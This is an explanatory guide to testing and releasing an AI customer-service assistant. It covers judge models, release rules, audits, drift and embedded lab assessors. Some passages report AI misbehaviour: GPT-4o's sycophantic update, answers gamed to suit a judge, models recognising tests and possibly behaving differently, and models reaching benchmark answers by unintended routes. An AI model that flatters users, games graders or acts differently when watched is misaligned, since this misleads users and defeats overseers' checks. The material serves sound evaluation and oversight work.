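To set tolerances, the shop should first ask each question twice in the same words. If the refund differs in 2% of these repeats and in 9% of reworded pairs, rewording accounts for about 7 points and randomness for the rest. In Fluri and colleagues' forecasting test, randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations of the rewording rule. Andrews and Sarkar got identical answers from GPT-OSS-120B in all five repeats for 95% of their questions, so averaging repeats did little to improve its consistency. The tolerance should also reflect the possible harm, allowing a harmless difference of five percentage points in a delivery forecast but not a $5 difference in a refund. For free text, the shop needs a judge model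 or a similarity score to compare the answers, and it should test that comparison on pairs employees have already classified.

Employees should deal with the most serious violations first. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, applied this approach to deployed models, using rules that score each violation's severity. One rule flags a self-driving car when its camera and laser sensor detect different objects. Depending on the rule, 88% to 100% of the violations they checked were real errors. The model had made many of these errors with high confidence, so a monitor that flagged only uncertain answers would have missed them.

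For each violation, an employee first confirms that the rule applies to the two questions and asks them again to see whether the problem persists. The employee then looks up the order to see which answer is wrong. Finding the cause can take longer, because the fault might lie in the prompt, the policy documents or the model. If a violation occurs during a live conversation about a refund, the software can hold the payment until an employee has decided.

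Employees should also grade a random sample of answers that satisfied every rule. Suppose engineers rewrite the assistant's prompt and the violation rate falls from 8% to 2%, but employees still find errors in 12% of the consistent answers. The new prompt has made the assistant more consistent without making those answers more accurate. As with benchmark questions, the shop should hide two or three rules from the engineers and run them only before a release.

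## Turning the layers into one decision

If the new version contradicts itself less often but employees find more errors in its answers, the shop needs a rule for combining these results to decide whether to release it. Most such rules are built from four parts. A weighted average combines the scores according to the weight given to each. Successive gates require a version to pass each layer in turn. A veto lets one layer block a release regardless of the other results. Escalation sends uncertain cases to people.

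| Rule | What it assumes | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | A gain on one layer makes up for a loss on another at a fixed rate | A gamed layer outweighs an honest one |
| Successive gates | Each layer has a sensible minimum, and different gates catch different faults | Many gates together stop good versions, while shared errors pass them all |
| Veto | The layer is rarely wrong when it objects | A single false alarm blocks a good version |
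| Escalation | The system knows which cases are uncertain, and people judge those better | Confident errors never reach a person |

### Averages and gates

If the judge's pass rate and the employees' pass rate count equally, a new version can lose 4 points with employees, gain 5 with the judge, and still score higher overall. Engineers who tune prompts against the judge will tend to find versions like this.

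Technology companies face the same choice in A/B tests, which give a new version to randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the gates that Spotify uses instead of an average. A change must significantly improve at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played. For every guardrail metric, such as podcast listening, the data must also rule out a loss larger than a set margin.

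Success metrics and guardrails need different statistical corrections. With several success metrics, a useless change has several chances to look good, so each metric needs a stricter significance test. Guardrails don't add to this risk, because a change has to pass all of them, but each one adds a chance of blocking a good change. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, all ten will pass it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To keep the overall chance at 80% with ten guardrails and a success metric, each test needs a 98.2% chance of giving the right result, which takes about 2.3 times as much data. A team that adds a guardrail after every incident without collecting more data will eventually block almost every change, including the good ones.

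Spotify's full rule also blocks a release if any metric gets significantly worse or if a check on the experiment itself fails. The shop should copy the check on the experiment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an early system that selected a broken judge prompt because the scoring software replaced missing scores with a default value, which happened to lower the measured error from 0.96 to 0.92. Rejecting any test with missing scores would have prevented this.

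### Putting exact checks ahead of the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues for giving exact checks a veto over a judge model. It describes software that improves AI agents, mostly ones that review contracts, by rewriting their instructions. One model drafts a change, and simple programs check it for problems such as too many edits. A judge model then grades the draft, but it can't overturn a rejection by the programs. If the draft passes both, the software applies it, reruns the test cases and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

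Over about fifty rounds on ten sets of test cases, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of these, but they lowered the pass rate when the software reran the tests, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge had read only the text of each change, which couldn't show how the agent would behave. Judging each change before rerunning the tests also saves money. In the one run with complete token counts, drafting and judging used about 15,000 tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge), while rerunning the tests used about 45 million.

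This is good evidence against letting a judge model make the final decision, but weaker evidence for exact checkers. Reruns caught the six worst changes, but a judge model scored those reruns on some of the test sets. Two of the 13 were arguably false alarms, because the drafting model's instructions allowed more examples than the checking program did. Another of the 13 was the broken prompt, which, elsewhere in the paper, passed the automatic gate until a person noticed it. The work is a field report rather than a controlled experiment. It used one family of models and single runs, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases.

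The shop could reasonably give its refund checker a veto, since a rule can determine whether a refund exceeded $100. But if a single failure triggers the veto, small error rates add up. If the checker wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, it will block 26% of faultless versions on a 300-question test (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). An employee should therefore check the order behind each flag before the veto takes effect.

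### Sending uncertain cases to people

A judge can also decide the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people. The difficulty is choosing how confident it must be. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold λ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement and δ is the chance that an unlucky sample of human labels leads to a bad threshold.

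Suppose the shop accepts 10% disagreement and sets δ at 10%. Employees grade 500 random answers, and the shop compares their grades with the judge's. These numbers are invented:

| Confidence required | Answers the judge keeps | Disagreements | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 4 (3.3%) | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 (5.0%) | 7.6% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 21 (7.0%) | 9.3% |
| 0.70 | 380 | 38 (10.0%) | 12.3% |

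The upper bound is the disagreement rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 10% of the time. The shop starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step, stopping at 0.80, the last step before the bound would exceed 10%. The judge would then decide 60% of cases. On a full day's conversations, having lay raters judge the other 4,000 at 60 cents each would cost $2,400, so the shop would use this method for release tests and samples rather than for all its traffic.

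The size of that remainder depends on how well confidence predicts agreement. The judges that Jung and colleagues tested were badly overconfident, so they prompted each judge several times with examples graded by different people and used the agreement between the resulting verdicts as its confidence. For GPT-4, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.22 to 0.10 on one benchmark. They also arranged judges in a cascade, in which a cheap model passes its uncertain cases to a stronger one and people get whatever remains. The table shows results over 1,000 random splits of the data, with 500 human labels for calibration and δ at 10%:

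| Test and target agreement | Rule | Cases judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| | GPT-4 decides when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| | Calibrated cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% | GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| | GPT-4 decides when its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
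| | Calibrated cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

With a target of 80% on the chatbot answers, a cascade that queried each judge only once decided 77.6% of cases at 21.5% of the cost of using GPT-4 for every case. The cases it left undecided were also harder for people, who agreed with the majority 82% of the time on those and 90% on the others.

The models are old, but the guarantee holds for any judge, provided the labelled answers resemble the new ones. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on another, and the target still held in over 90% of runs. That is reassuring about ordinary new versions, but not about a version that engineers have tuned to score well with the judge.

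The guarantee also covers only overall agreement, not the errors that matter most. If bad answers are rare enough, a judge that passes all of them can still meet the guarantee. The shop should calibrate separately on the answers the judge passes, and again on those about refunds.

Some uncertain cases need more evidence rather than human review. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has the judge look for relevant documents before it abstains on a factual question. The shop would fetch the order record first and ask an employee only if the judge was still unsure.

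### When the judges agree and are wrong

Escalation can't catch errors that look certain, such as the 9.1% of unanimous verdicts that Kohli found to be wrong.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, found the same problem when one small model answered medical questions eight times. On one set of exam questions, the model gave the same answer all eight times in 746 cases, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and had the model answer again. It gave up 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones, so it kept most of its wrong answers. When the researchers combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, they could answer somewhat more than half of the unanimous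 questions with an error rate of 9.0%, a modest improvement on 13.4%.

Asking another model often doesn't help either. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 verdicts that one judge got wrong with confidence and checked how three other judges ruled on the same cases. The others repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. The shop therefore has to send a random sample of confident, unanimous verdicts to employees. If they check 300 and find no errors, the true error rate among these verdicts is probably below 1%.

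Variation in a judge's scores is also a weak signal for escalation. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) had a smaller judge score each answer eight times and tested whether to send the answers with the most variable scores to a larger judge. In pairs of one case the judge got wrong and one it got right, the wrong one had the more variable scores only 60% of the time. Averaging the eight scores and adding one sentence to the prompt about what mattered for that type of question worked better. This reached 85.8% accuracy, 13.5 points above a single pass by a larger model, at 1.3 times the cost.

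Variation is more useful for deciding where to repeat a judgement. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides judge calls among answers in proportion to the variance of their scores. If two answers have variances of 1 and 9, the second gets nine of every ten calls. In the paper's tests, this matched the worst-case error of the best practical alternative with about half the calls. As with any repetition, it doesn't correct errors the judge makes consistently.

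### Deciding which judges to call

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use human-labelled cases to decide which judges are worth paying for. They start with an empty panel and measure how much each candidate would reduce the squared error of the panel's predictions on cases not used for fitting. They add the best candidate if the reduction exceeds a threshold, and repeat this until no candidate qualifies. This gives them a panel for general use. They then repeat the search within each type of case, so a judge that adds little overall may still be used for one type.

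| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges | Cost of all judges | Cost of selected judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Safety of responses (JailbreakBench) | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Faulty programs that pass public tests (MBPP) | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 5.0 | 1.7 |
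| Chatbot preferences (Arena) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 7.0 | 1.0 |

The percentages are accuracy, and cost is measured in calls to a judge model. An exact checker counts as 0.1 calls, which is why the programming task has such a low cost. On chatbot preferences, the method stopped after keeping one judge.

The selected panels mainly save money. When Zhu and colleagues called every judge and learned the best weights from labelled data, the full panel had a lower squared error than the selected one in nine of ten comparisons, though often only slightly. The large gain on LLMBar also depended on knowing which questions were written to mislead judges. A shop doesn't have that information, but it could send questions to judges by topic, such as refund questions to a judge that is good at policy.

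When the researchers added four exact copies of one judge to the candidates, their method ignored the copies. A jury weighted by estimated reliability counted them as extra support, and its error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286. With half the labelled data, the method's accuracy on LLMBar and JailbreakBench barely changed, but the plans it chose overlapped with the originals by only about a quarter. So the shop shouldn't conclude much about a judge from its place in the plan.

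### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company weighed conflicting evidence about an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Offline evaluations, which test a model before users see it, generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the positive signals from users.

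OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

The two favourable layers were less independent than they appeared. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and its A/B tests also counted those ratings. Any preference users had for agreeable answers would therefore have affected both the training and the tests.

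The update would almost certainly have passed whether the existing measures were averaged or used as gates, because none of them tested for sycophancy. A veto for the expert testers would have stopped it. An escalation rule that delayed any release when testers and metrics disagreed might also have stopped it, but only if the investigators had worked out what the testers were sensing.

The cost of such a rule depends on how often testers object to good updates, which OpenAI doesn't report. The newsletter Interconnects considers odd-feeling models common and says that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. Suppose there are ten testers who judge independently. Each has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound update and a 30% chance of noticing a real fault. These rates are invented:

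| Testers needed to delay a release | Faulty updates delayed | Sound updates delayed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 40% |
| Two | 85% | 9% |

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If four of the five were sound, delaying a release after one objection would cause 1.6 needless delays a year, and delaying only after two would cause about one every three years. If a delay means a week of extra testing while the old version keeps running, the delays under even the first rule seem minor compared with releasing a harmful update to hundreds of millions of people. For a small shop whose old version has a serious fault, a week's delay could do more harm. After the incident, OpenAI committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good, and to adding sycophancy tests.

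### The shop's decision

Suppose the shop now has all its results for the new version. The numbers are again invented. The corrected pass rate combines the judge's verdicts with employees' grades, as described earlier.

| Layer | Old version | New version | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 300 questions | 80% | 84% | +4 points (0.5 to 7.5) |
| Raw judge pass rate | 80% | 85% | +5 points (4 to 6) |
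| Corrected pass rate, 200 questions graded | 74% | 74% | 0 points (−5 to +5) |
| Experts' blind choices, 240 pairs | 70 wins | 70 wins, 100 ties | 0 points (−10 to +10) |
| Contradictions, 500 pairs of questions | 5% | 9% | +4 points (1 to 7) |

The first rule is a weighted average. It gives the benchmark and the raw judge score weights of 0.3 each, experts 0.2 and contradictions 0.2, and releases a version that gains at least 1 point overall:

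0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.9

The shop releases the new version, and would have done so even if contradictions had risen by 8.5 points. If it used the corrected pass rate instead of the raw judge score, the total would fall to 0.4 and it would keep the old version, so the release depends on a gain that disappears when employees check it.

The second rule uses gates. The new version needs a significant gain in either the corrected pass rate or the experts' choices, and the data must rule out a fall of more than 2 points on the benchmark or a rise of more than 2 points in contradictions. It fails the first requirement and the limit on contradictions, so the shop rejects it. The new version could still be better, because the interval for the corrected pass rate includes a gain of 5 points. The shop would need to grade roughly 900 questions instead of 200 to have an 80% chance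 of detecting a real gain of 3 points.

The third rule delays the release whenever scores improve on a layer that engineers used for tuning but the human results don't improve. Employees then spend about a day reading the 45 contradictory pairs and find that 30 concern return deadlines. The engineers had picked the new prompt for its judge score. The prompt encourages the assistant to state a deadline without looking up the purchase date, and the judge gave these confident answers high scores.

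The shop keeps the old version, has the engineers correct the prompt and tests the result on new questions. The second rule would have led to the same decision sooner, but the engineers also learned from the investigation what to fix. Even if the contradictions had been harmless, the shop would have had no reliable evidence that customers would get better answers.

If a team can choose among the three rules after seeing the results, people can argue for the average to get a release approved or for the gates to block it. If each rule wrongly approves a useless version 5% of the time and the rules' mistakes are independent, a team that chooses afterwards can approve it 14% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues add that without a written rule, nobody can control the risk of a wrong decision, and different teams apply different standards.

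The shop should therefore write down its rule before the first test, including the margins, the number of answers to grade and what counts as an objection from a tester. It should also name who may override the rule and require a written reason. If managers override the contradiction limit in four releases out of five, the limit is probably wrong, and the shop should change it before the next test starts.

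## Detecting when a layer is being gamed

Even a rule that the shop wrote down in advance will give bad decisions if one of its layers stops tracking target quality. The main sign is that layers whose results used to rise and fall together no longer do. For example, the judge and the employees may have agreed about which of the last ten versions were better, but now the judge's scores rise steadily while employees see no improvement. This can also happen for reasons other than gaming, so each kind of gap needs a follow-up test.

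| What comes apart | Likely cause | Innocent explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark up, private one flat | The model has learned the public questions | The private set is near its ceiling or tests other skills | Write new questions in the style of the public ones |
| Training reward up, held-out judge flat | The assistant exploits the reward model's errors | The held-out judge is too coarse to see small gains | Have employees grade early and late answers blind, including those with the highest rewards |
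| Judge up, people flat | Answers have come to suit the judge's tastes | Too few human grades; people can't see the improvement in the time allowed | Give experts the order records and the answers on which the two disagree |
| Human approval up, exact checker flat | Answers are more persuasive but no more correct | Tone has improved, which the checker doesn't cover | Have an expert check the facts without a time limit |
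| Test scores up, complaints also up | The tests no longer resemble real use, or the model recognises them | The shop has more customers, or different ones | Replay recent customer questions in the test |

Gaming can raise scores on several layers at once if those layers share errors, so it doesn't always open a gap between them. After Zhou's training, for example, judges from three model families all accepted more wrong answers. The shop should therefore compare layers that work in different ways.

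Small human samples also make it hard to tell a real gap from chance. Suppose the judge disagrees with employees on about 15% of answers, and employees grade 200 new answers for each release. The difference between the judge's pass rate and theirs has a standard error of about 2.7 points (√(0.15/200)), and the change in that difference from one release to the next has a standard error of 3.9. If the judge's pass rate exceeds the employees' by 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 points over five releases, no single step is bigger than 3 points, and each could easily be chance. But a straight line fitted to all five differences rises by 2.2 points per release, with a standard error of 0.9. The shop should therefore plot the difference over time instead of looking only at the latest release.

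### Random audits

An audit is a close check of answers that have already been through a layer. Suppose a share r of the answers that the judge passes are bad. The chance that n random ones are all good is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that r is below 1%, the shop needs a sample so large that, if r were 1%, a clean result would occur at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1

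The auditors therefore need to check 299 answers and find no bad ones. Checking them at five minutes each takes about 25 hours. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 clean answers, while ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

If the auditors find one bad answer among the 299, they can't make the same claim. To allow for one bad answer, the shop needs to audit 473 answers, and it has to choose that plan before the audit starts, because extending a failed audit gives the shop a second chance to pass. These sample sizes are also only right if auditors recognise every bad answer. If they miss one in five, the shop needs 373 clean answers instead of 299.

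Auditors are more likely to find gamed answers among a layer's highest scorers, because gaming raises scores. Many teams, however, check only the answers a layer has flagged. Suppose the judge passes 8,000 of a day's 10,000 answers. It consistently overrates answers with a particular fault, and all 100 answers with that fault are among its 1,000 highest scorers. Auditors who read only the 2,000 failed answers will find none of the 100. A random sample of 299 passed answers will include about four of them, and a random sample of 299 from the top 1,000 will include about 30.

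The shop should take both kinds of sample, but it can't simply pool them. If 10% of the top 1,000 answers and 1% of the other 7,000 are bad, the overall rate is 170 in 8,000, or 2.1%. Pooling two equal samples would give 5.5%. Auditors should also read some of the flagged answers to see how often the judge fails good ones.

Auditors can also divide a sample by type of question and measure agreement separately for each type. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow the rules of research integrity, had three people label 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of phrasing the requests. Agreement was lowest on the covert requests, both among the people and between people and judge models. The two judge models had an overall kappa of 0.942 with each other, and an evaluator who saw only that figure would have missed the lower agreement on covert requests.

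### Planted items

An audit can't show how many faults a layer missed in answers nobody read. Each month, the shop can rerun the planted-fault test it used before adopting the judge to see whether the judge still catches faults.

Suppose the judge missed 10% of planted faults when the shop adopted it, and the shop now plants 50 a month. If the miss rate hasn't changed, the judge should miss about five a month. If the shop investigates whenever it misses ten or more, there will be a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the miss rate has doubled to 20%, the shop has a 56% chance of noticing in any one month and an 80% chance of noticing within two. Detecting a smaller change takes more planted faults or more months.

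Planted items can also test people and programs. An employee can put a refund of $101 in a test database to see whether the exact checker flags it, or slip a few faulty answers into an auditor's sample. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted items so that none reaches a customer or triggers a real payment.

Another useful test is to give a judge two copies of the same answer, which it should call a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) develops this into an audit. The title refers to the small signal a light sensor gives in complete darkness. A judge that called every pair a tie would pass this test perfectly, so the audit separately checks that the judge can pick the better answer when there is one.

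Planted faults cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of, and gaming tends to produce new ones. When auditors find a new kind of error in live answers, the shop should plant examples of it the next month. If the judge still catches 48 of 50 planted faults while auditors find more and more bad answers, the planted faults are out of date.

### Drift

Layers can also start to disagree without any gaming, because one of them has drifted. The judge's provider may have updated the model, an engineer may have edited its prompt, or customers may be asking about different things. The shop can tell these causes apart if it keeps old answers and their scores.

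Suppose the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 86%. To find the cause, the shop has the judge rescore 500 stored answers, 80% of which it passed in the spring. If it now passes 86% of them, the judge or its prompt has changed, because the answers are the same. If it still passes 80%, the assistant or the questions have changed, and the shop can tell which by running the old version of the assistant on this month's questions.

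A change in what customers ask can move the pass rate even when every layer works as before. If the assistant passes 90% of delivery questions and 60% of refund questions, its pass rate falls from 84% to 81% when refund questions grow from 20% of the total last month to 30% this month. Recalculating this month's results with last month's proportions gives 84% again, so the assistant has not got worse.

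Sometimes the shop replaces the judge on purpose. The new judge may be harsher or more lenient than the old one, which can break a trend in the scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, Llama 4 Maverick marked about 40 points lower than people on a 1,000-point scale. The audit found that severity matters when evaluators use the scores themselves. It did not show that severity changes which judges agree best with people, though it might have missed a small effect. The shop should run the old and new judges side by side on the same answers for at least one release. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) suggests comparing the judges' accuracy, their biases and how far their errors overlap, and checking whether the scoring software can still read the verdicts.

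### Drift or ordinary noise?

Before the shop treats a changed verdict as drift, it has to know how often the judge changes its verdict when nothing else has changed. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports two studies that measured this, with thresholds fixed in advance. The studies were meant to test whether a model can predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct, but neither got past checking the measuring instrument.

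In the first, an observer model received 80 arithmetic tasks, each with four worked solutions by another model. It saw the first quarter, half, three quarters or all of a solution and estimated the chance that the final answer was right. For a tenth of the tasks, Zhu and Zhang asked again in the same session and compared the two rankings of the four solutions. The median rank correlation was 0.40, below the 0.90 they required, and 29 of the 31 usable comparisons fell below that threshold. All 3,312 requests got a valid reply, so failed requests did not cause the shortfall.

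The figure of 0.40 understates the observer's consistency. The probability it gave a solution typically changed by less than 0.01 between repeats. But in about 84% of tasks the four solutions were all correct or all wrong, so their scores were almost tied and tiny changes reordered them. More sampling doesn't solve this. In a simulation that averaged 500 samples for each measurement, none of 500 runs reached 0.90. Rankings of nearly tied solutions can therefore be unreliable, but this doesn't imply that judge scores are mostly random. Norman and colleagues found that some judges had a reliability above 0.95 between repeats when they compared ordinary pairs of answers.

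In the second study, a judge ranked ten candidates, and Zhu and Zhang repeated 100 identical requests a day later. The full ranking was the same 78 times and the top choice 95 times, so a judge looks much more stable when the evaluator uses only its top choice. They also repeated the requests ten times over two days. Pairs of runs agreed about as often on the same day (80.5%) as on different days (80.0%), which counts against their initial suspicion that the model had changed overnight. Models from four providers showed similar instability, with median agreement of 74% to 88%.

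One possible cause of the instability at the four providers is that they process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly changes the arithmetic. When Zhu and Zhang ran a judge on a server under their own control, the share of rankings that differed between repeats rose from 1.3% to 10.8% when the server was busy. They did not establish that batching explains the providers' instability.

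The shop can copy the design on a small scale by sending 100 stored requests twice in one afternoon and again a month later. If 4 verdicts change within the afternoon and 5 over the month, there is no evidence of drift. The shop should also record the model version named in each reply, since a provider may switch a general model name to a newer model without notice. Using a fixed version helps, but its output can still vary.

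### How repeated use wears out a hidden set

How quickly a hidden set of questions becomes unreliable as a test depends on what engineers learn each time they use it. Suppose a release test approves an inadequate version of a model 5% of the time, and engineers submit ten inadequate versions. The chance that at least one passes could be as high as 50%. To keep that chance to 5%, the release team has to make the test strict enough that each inadequate version has only a 0.5% chance of passing.

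This correction works on a single set of questions if the engineers hear only "failed" after each attempt and stop at the first pass. Their tenth version is then the one they would have submitted after any nine failures, so it can't have adapted to particular hidden questions. If they hear the exact score out of 200, they can respond differently to each of the 201 possible scores. Their third version could then be any of about 40,000 (201²), some of which may suit the hidden questions by chance, and a small correction can't account for that many possibilities.

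In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a way to give more feedback safely. Engineers have a working set of questions, and the software keeps a hidden set and runs each version on both. If the two pass rates are close, the software returns only the working set's rate, which tells the engineers little about the hidden questions. If the rates differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden set's rate with some random noise added. The software also adds noise to the threshold so that engineers can't work out exactly where it lies. After a fixed number of these noisy replies, somebody has to replace the hidden set.

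The method can answer a very large number of queries as long as few of them reveal a gap. It suits large benchmarks better than small ones like the shop's. With 300 working questions and 200 hidden ones, the two pass rates will typically differ by about 3.7 points by chance, so the threshold would have to be 7 points or more, and the software would not reveal any smaller amount of overfitting. With 10,000 questions in each set, a threshold of a little over 1 point would be enough.

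A simpler limit is more practical for the shop. The release team could allow ten attempts on each hidden set, report only an overall pass or fail for each attempt, and record every attempt. It would draw a new set after the tenth attempt or after any leak of the questions.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It can undermine every layer at once, because graders, exact checkers, judges and consistency checks all examine the same test behaviour. If the assistant looks up purchase dates carefully in tests but carelessly with customers, every layer may measure the test behaviour correctly, and their results will agree.

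*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agents' work, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest model scored highest.

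Those scores measure what models can do when asked directly. A model might not consider the question unprompted, or might not answer it honestly. Models also often mistake real use for testing. In a separate comparison, six models judged records of real coding work, and about half of their verdicts were "test". So when a model calls a benchmark question a test, that alone is weak evidence that it can tell tests from real use.

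Models' unprompted mentions of being tested are an even less complete guide to whether they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite 2025 findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning discussed being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some safety tests, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A lower rate does not necessarily mean that a model recognises fewer tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's statement that this model mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could often recognise them without saying so.

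Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one recent study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites work showing that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Still, one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

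The known effect was small on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In a correction to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it had flagged 11 correct answers that the model reached in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those 11 questions, the model still got 8 right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's investigation as an example of a model exploiting its knowledge that a task is a test. The drop in score reflects only the unintended solutions that Anthropic found, and a web search benchmark provides little evidence about whether a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching.

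The shop can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations, with personal details removed. It should also compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in live use. Suppose the assistant looks up the purchase date in 97% of test conversations about returns and 88% of live ones. Some live customers may have given the date themselves, so the shop should replay the live conversations in the test environment. If the assistant looks up the date far more often in the replays than it did live, something about the test is affecting it, and the shop should rely more on audits of live answers.

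### Who should own each layer

People who benefit from a high score shouldn't control the layer that produces it. The engineers can own the layers they use every day, and the release team can own the layers that measure the finished version. Customer service staff are best placed to own the rubric and the human grades, since they deal with the consequences of bad answers. Somebody who reports to neither the engineers nor the release team should draw the audit samples and keep the list of planted items. In a small shop this could be the bookkeeper, who only needs to know how to pick random order numbers.

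A benchmark is safer still when someone outside the company owns it, because this also protects against honest mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5's training data included both the public training questions and the public test questions of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) first stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions. The mistake did little damage because the benchmark's owners kept a semi-private set on which Anthropic had not trained, and the corrected card shows the scores they reported for it.

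### Assessors inside the labs

Customers can't check how a developer tests its own models, but a few outside organisations now do so from inside the companies. Outside evaluations had usually been much more limited. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, replies to a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few of its own tests over 10 business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

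In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment.

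Access to non-public data allowed METR to challenge Anthropic's conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers, however, can't fully check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it.

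Inside access also lets assessors examine earlier stages of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo has since agreed to place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work in which models came to favour graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Assessors might detect that trend by comparing checkpoints, but they could not see it from the final model alone.

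OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot, which starts in early December 2026:

| Transluce can | Transluce cannot |
|---|---|
| Read models' raw reasoning and many past transcripts | Get further access unless OpenAI agrees |
| Review selected internal alignment evaluations | Choose its embedded staff without OpenAI's approval |
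| Examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally | Publish results about internal-only models |
| Report which requests for access OpenAI refused | Prevent OpenAI from requesting redactions |
| Give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | |

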